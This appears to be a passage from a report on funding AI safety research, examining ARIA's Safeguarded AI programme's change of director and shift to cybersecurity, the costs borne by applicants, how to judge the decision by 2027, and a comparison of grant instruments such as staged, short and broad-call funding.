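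Ammann became programme director in 2026, when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role after almost three years. She had been helping to run the programme since before it began, so her appointment was unlikely to cause another change of course. ARIA (2026) argues that fixed terms force directors to cut projects that aren't working and support promising ones. Fixed terms might also encourage directors to prefer work that will show results before their term ends.

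### What stayed fixed

The tooling teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives. The total budget and planned end in 2027 also stayed the same, as did the belief that mathematical proof is a good way to make AI's work trustworthy. The agency describes its vision as unchanged, but in Ammann's thesis the programme's main aim is now to make society more resilient, because she thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

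ARIA kept much of its approach and changed the problem it was trying to solve, whereas most of the research groups in earlier sections kept their problem and changed their approach. ARIA's kind of change can be sensible when a funder has already paid for useful tools and skilled people, but it is risky because people with a favourite method can nearly always find another use for it. ARIA's best defence is that software security is a pressing problem in its own right, and that AI is making it worse by helping attackers.

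Ammann also divides the programme by time horizon. The tooling teams do long-term, speculative work on theory and infrastructure, while the application teams use what AI can do now. On its funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites cybersecurity proposals in quarterly batches and says it may pause or close the call early. The chosen teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. The director can therefore change the applications often without disrupting the tooling teams, whose work needs several years.

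### Who paid for the change

The applicants for the cancelled award bore much of the loss. If ARIA filled all five places in the first phase, the teams spent between 17.5 and 35 person-months on their proposals, and ARIA paid for that work. Applicants outside the first phase had to prepare proposals of 30 to 50 pages at their own expense, and some had presumably asked other funders for conditional promises. The applicants had less reason than Dalrymple to be grateful that ARIA let him move so quickly, but they would have lost more if ARIA had carried on for months and then chosen nobody.

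The tooling teams may also have lost the planned maintainer of their code. Under the original timetable, the winner of the £18 million award would have approved the teams' early requirements in May 2026 and taken over maintenance in 2027. Ammann now lists the tools' long-term maintenance among the programme's open questions.

### What would show whether ARIA was right

The natural time to check ARIA's decision is the end of 2027, when the award would have ended. Independent researchers could give the best general AI systems ARIA's tools and the four jobs the non-profit would have worked on. If the systems can build sound models of a power grid, reason about them, check plans and train safe controllers, the companies supplied what ARIA expected. If the systems can verify software but make poor models of physical systems, ARIA dropped the machine-learning work too early.

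We will learn less about this from the programme's own results. By moving to cybersecurity, ARIA chose an area where AI was already advancing quickly, so it could succeed there even if the capabilities needed for power grids did not arrive. Ammann hopes to produce verified systems that users can compare with existing ones, and tools that other people will build on after 2027. Success on both counts would show that the new plan was good, but not that it was better than the old one, because nobody will know what the non-profit would have done with £18 million.

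A fair check should also account for what ARIA knew at the time. Ammann's thesis cites a later case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This supports Dalrymple's expectation about software, but he could not have used it in 2025.

### Short grants and broad calls

A funder that doesn't want to manage a programme so closely can give short grants and decide at each renewal whether to continue. This avoids committing money far ahead, but the funder may have to decide before the work has produced anything to learn from.

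If a funder needs six months to decide on a renewal, a group with a one-year grant has to apply after six months. If the group's first informative test comes after twelve months, it will have no result to report when it applies, and the funder will have to judge it by its writing or by a smaller project. To use the test result, the funder would have to offer a grant of at least eighteen months. A funder that can decide in one month needs to offer only thirteen, so faster decisions can partly substitute for longer grants.

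Applications also use up research time. If ten groups each spend two person-months applying for a grant that pays for 24 person-months of work, the applications take 20 person-months in total. Conjecture used up some research time in this way when it worked to make its research clear to funders. A grant can also be too small for researchers to answer the question it is meant for. If the decisive experiment needs £100,000 of computing power, two people may work for some months on a £50,000 grant without finding out whether their approach works.

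A broad funding call lets researchers propose the approaches. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, ran a call in 2025 covering 21 areas of technical AI safety. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, invites ideas from fields as different as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Such calls can reach people a programme director would never have thought of. Conjecture's Refine programme also aimed to do this but largely failed.

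A broad call for proposals does not ensure that each approach gets enough time. A funder could support fifty approaches for a year each and give none of them a fair trial. Even when a call lists many topics, reviewers who score proposals one at a time and all prefer quick, measurable results may choose thirty projects that depend on the same assumption. Funders could reduce this risk by looking at the likely winners together before making a final choice. ARIA said it would consider the programme's whole portfolio when it chose the first-phase teams, though it did not mention shared assumptions as a reason.

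### Who may change course

| Instrument | Who may change the approach | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long award to a person | The researcher, without asking | The funder, which cannot easily move the money |
| Staged grant | The funder between stages; the researchers within a stage | The funder for the early stages; researchers who fail a stage and lose their income |
| Active programme direction | The programme director | Applicants and grantees in the areas the director drops |
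| Parallel grants | The funder, when it narrows the field | The funder, which pays for work it will not continue; the groups it drops |
| Short project grant | The funder, at each renewal | The researchers |
| Broad call | Applicants when they propose; the funder when it writes the next call | Applicants who prepare proposals without pay; the funder if its projects share a flaw |

Funders can combine these instruments, as ARIA did. The right combination depends largely on whether there is a trustworthy early test. Parallel grants followed by a quick choice make sense when the test is good. If it is poor, the funder would do better to support a few different approaches for longer, since a cut after the first year would often remove the wrong ones. Long awards to people make sense when the funder can judge researchers better than it can judge their plans.

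For the group of five, a funder that mainly trusts the people could pay all five for three years and let them move from theory to interpretability when they see fit. A funder that mainly trusts the theory could promise eighteen months, agree on the ten test cases at the start and use the last six months to decide whether to continue. It should then promise a further six months' pay if it decides not to continue. That would add at most 2.5 person-years of pay, a sixth of the original fifteen, and give the theorists time to find other work. The funder could make this payment conditional on the group publishing an account of what failed, so that the next group with the same idea would not have to start from scratch.
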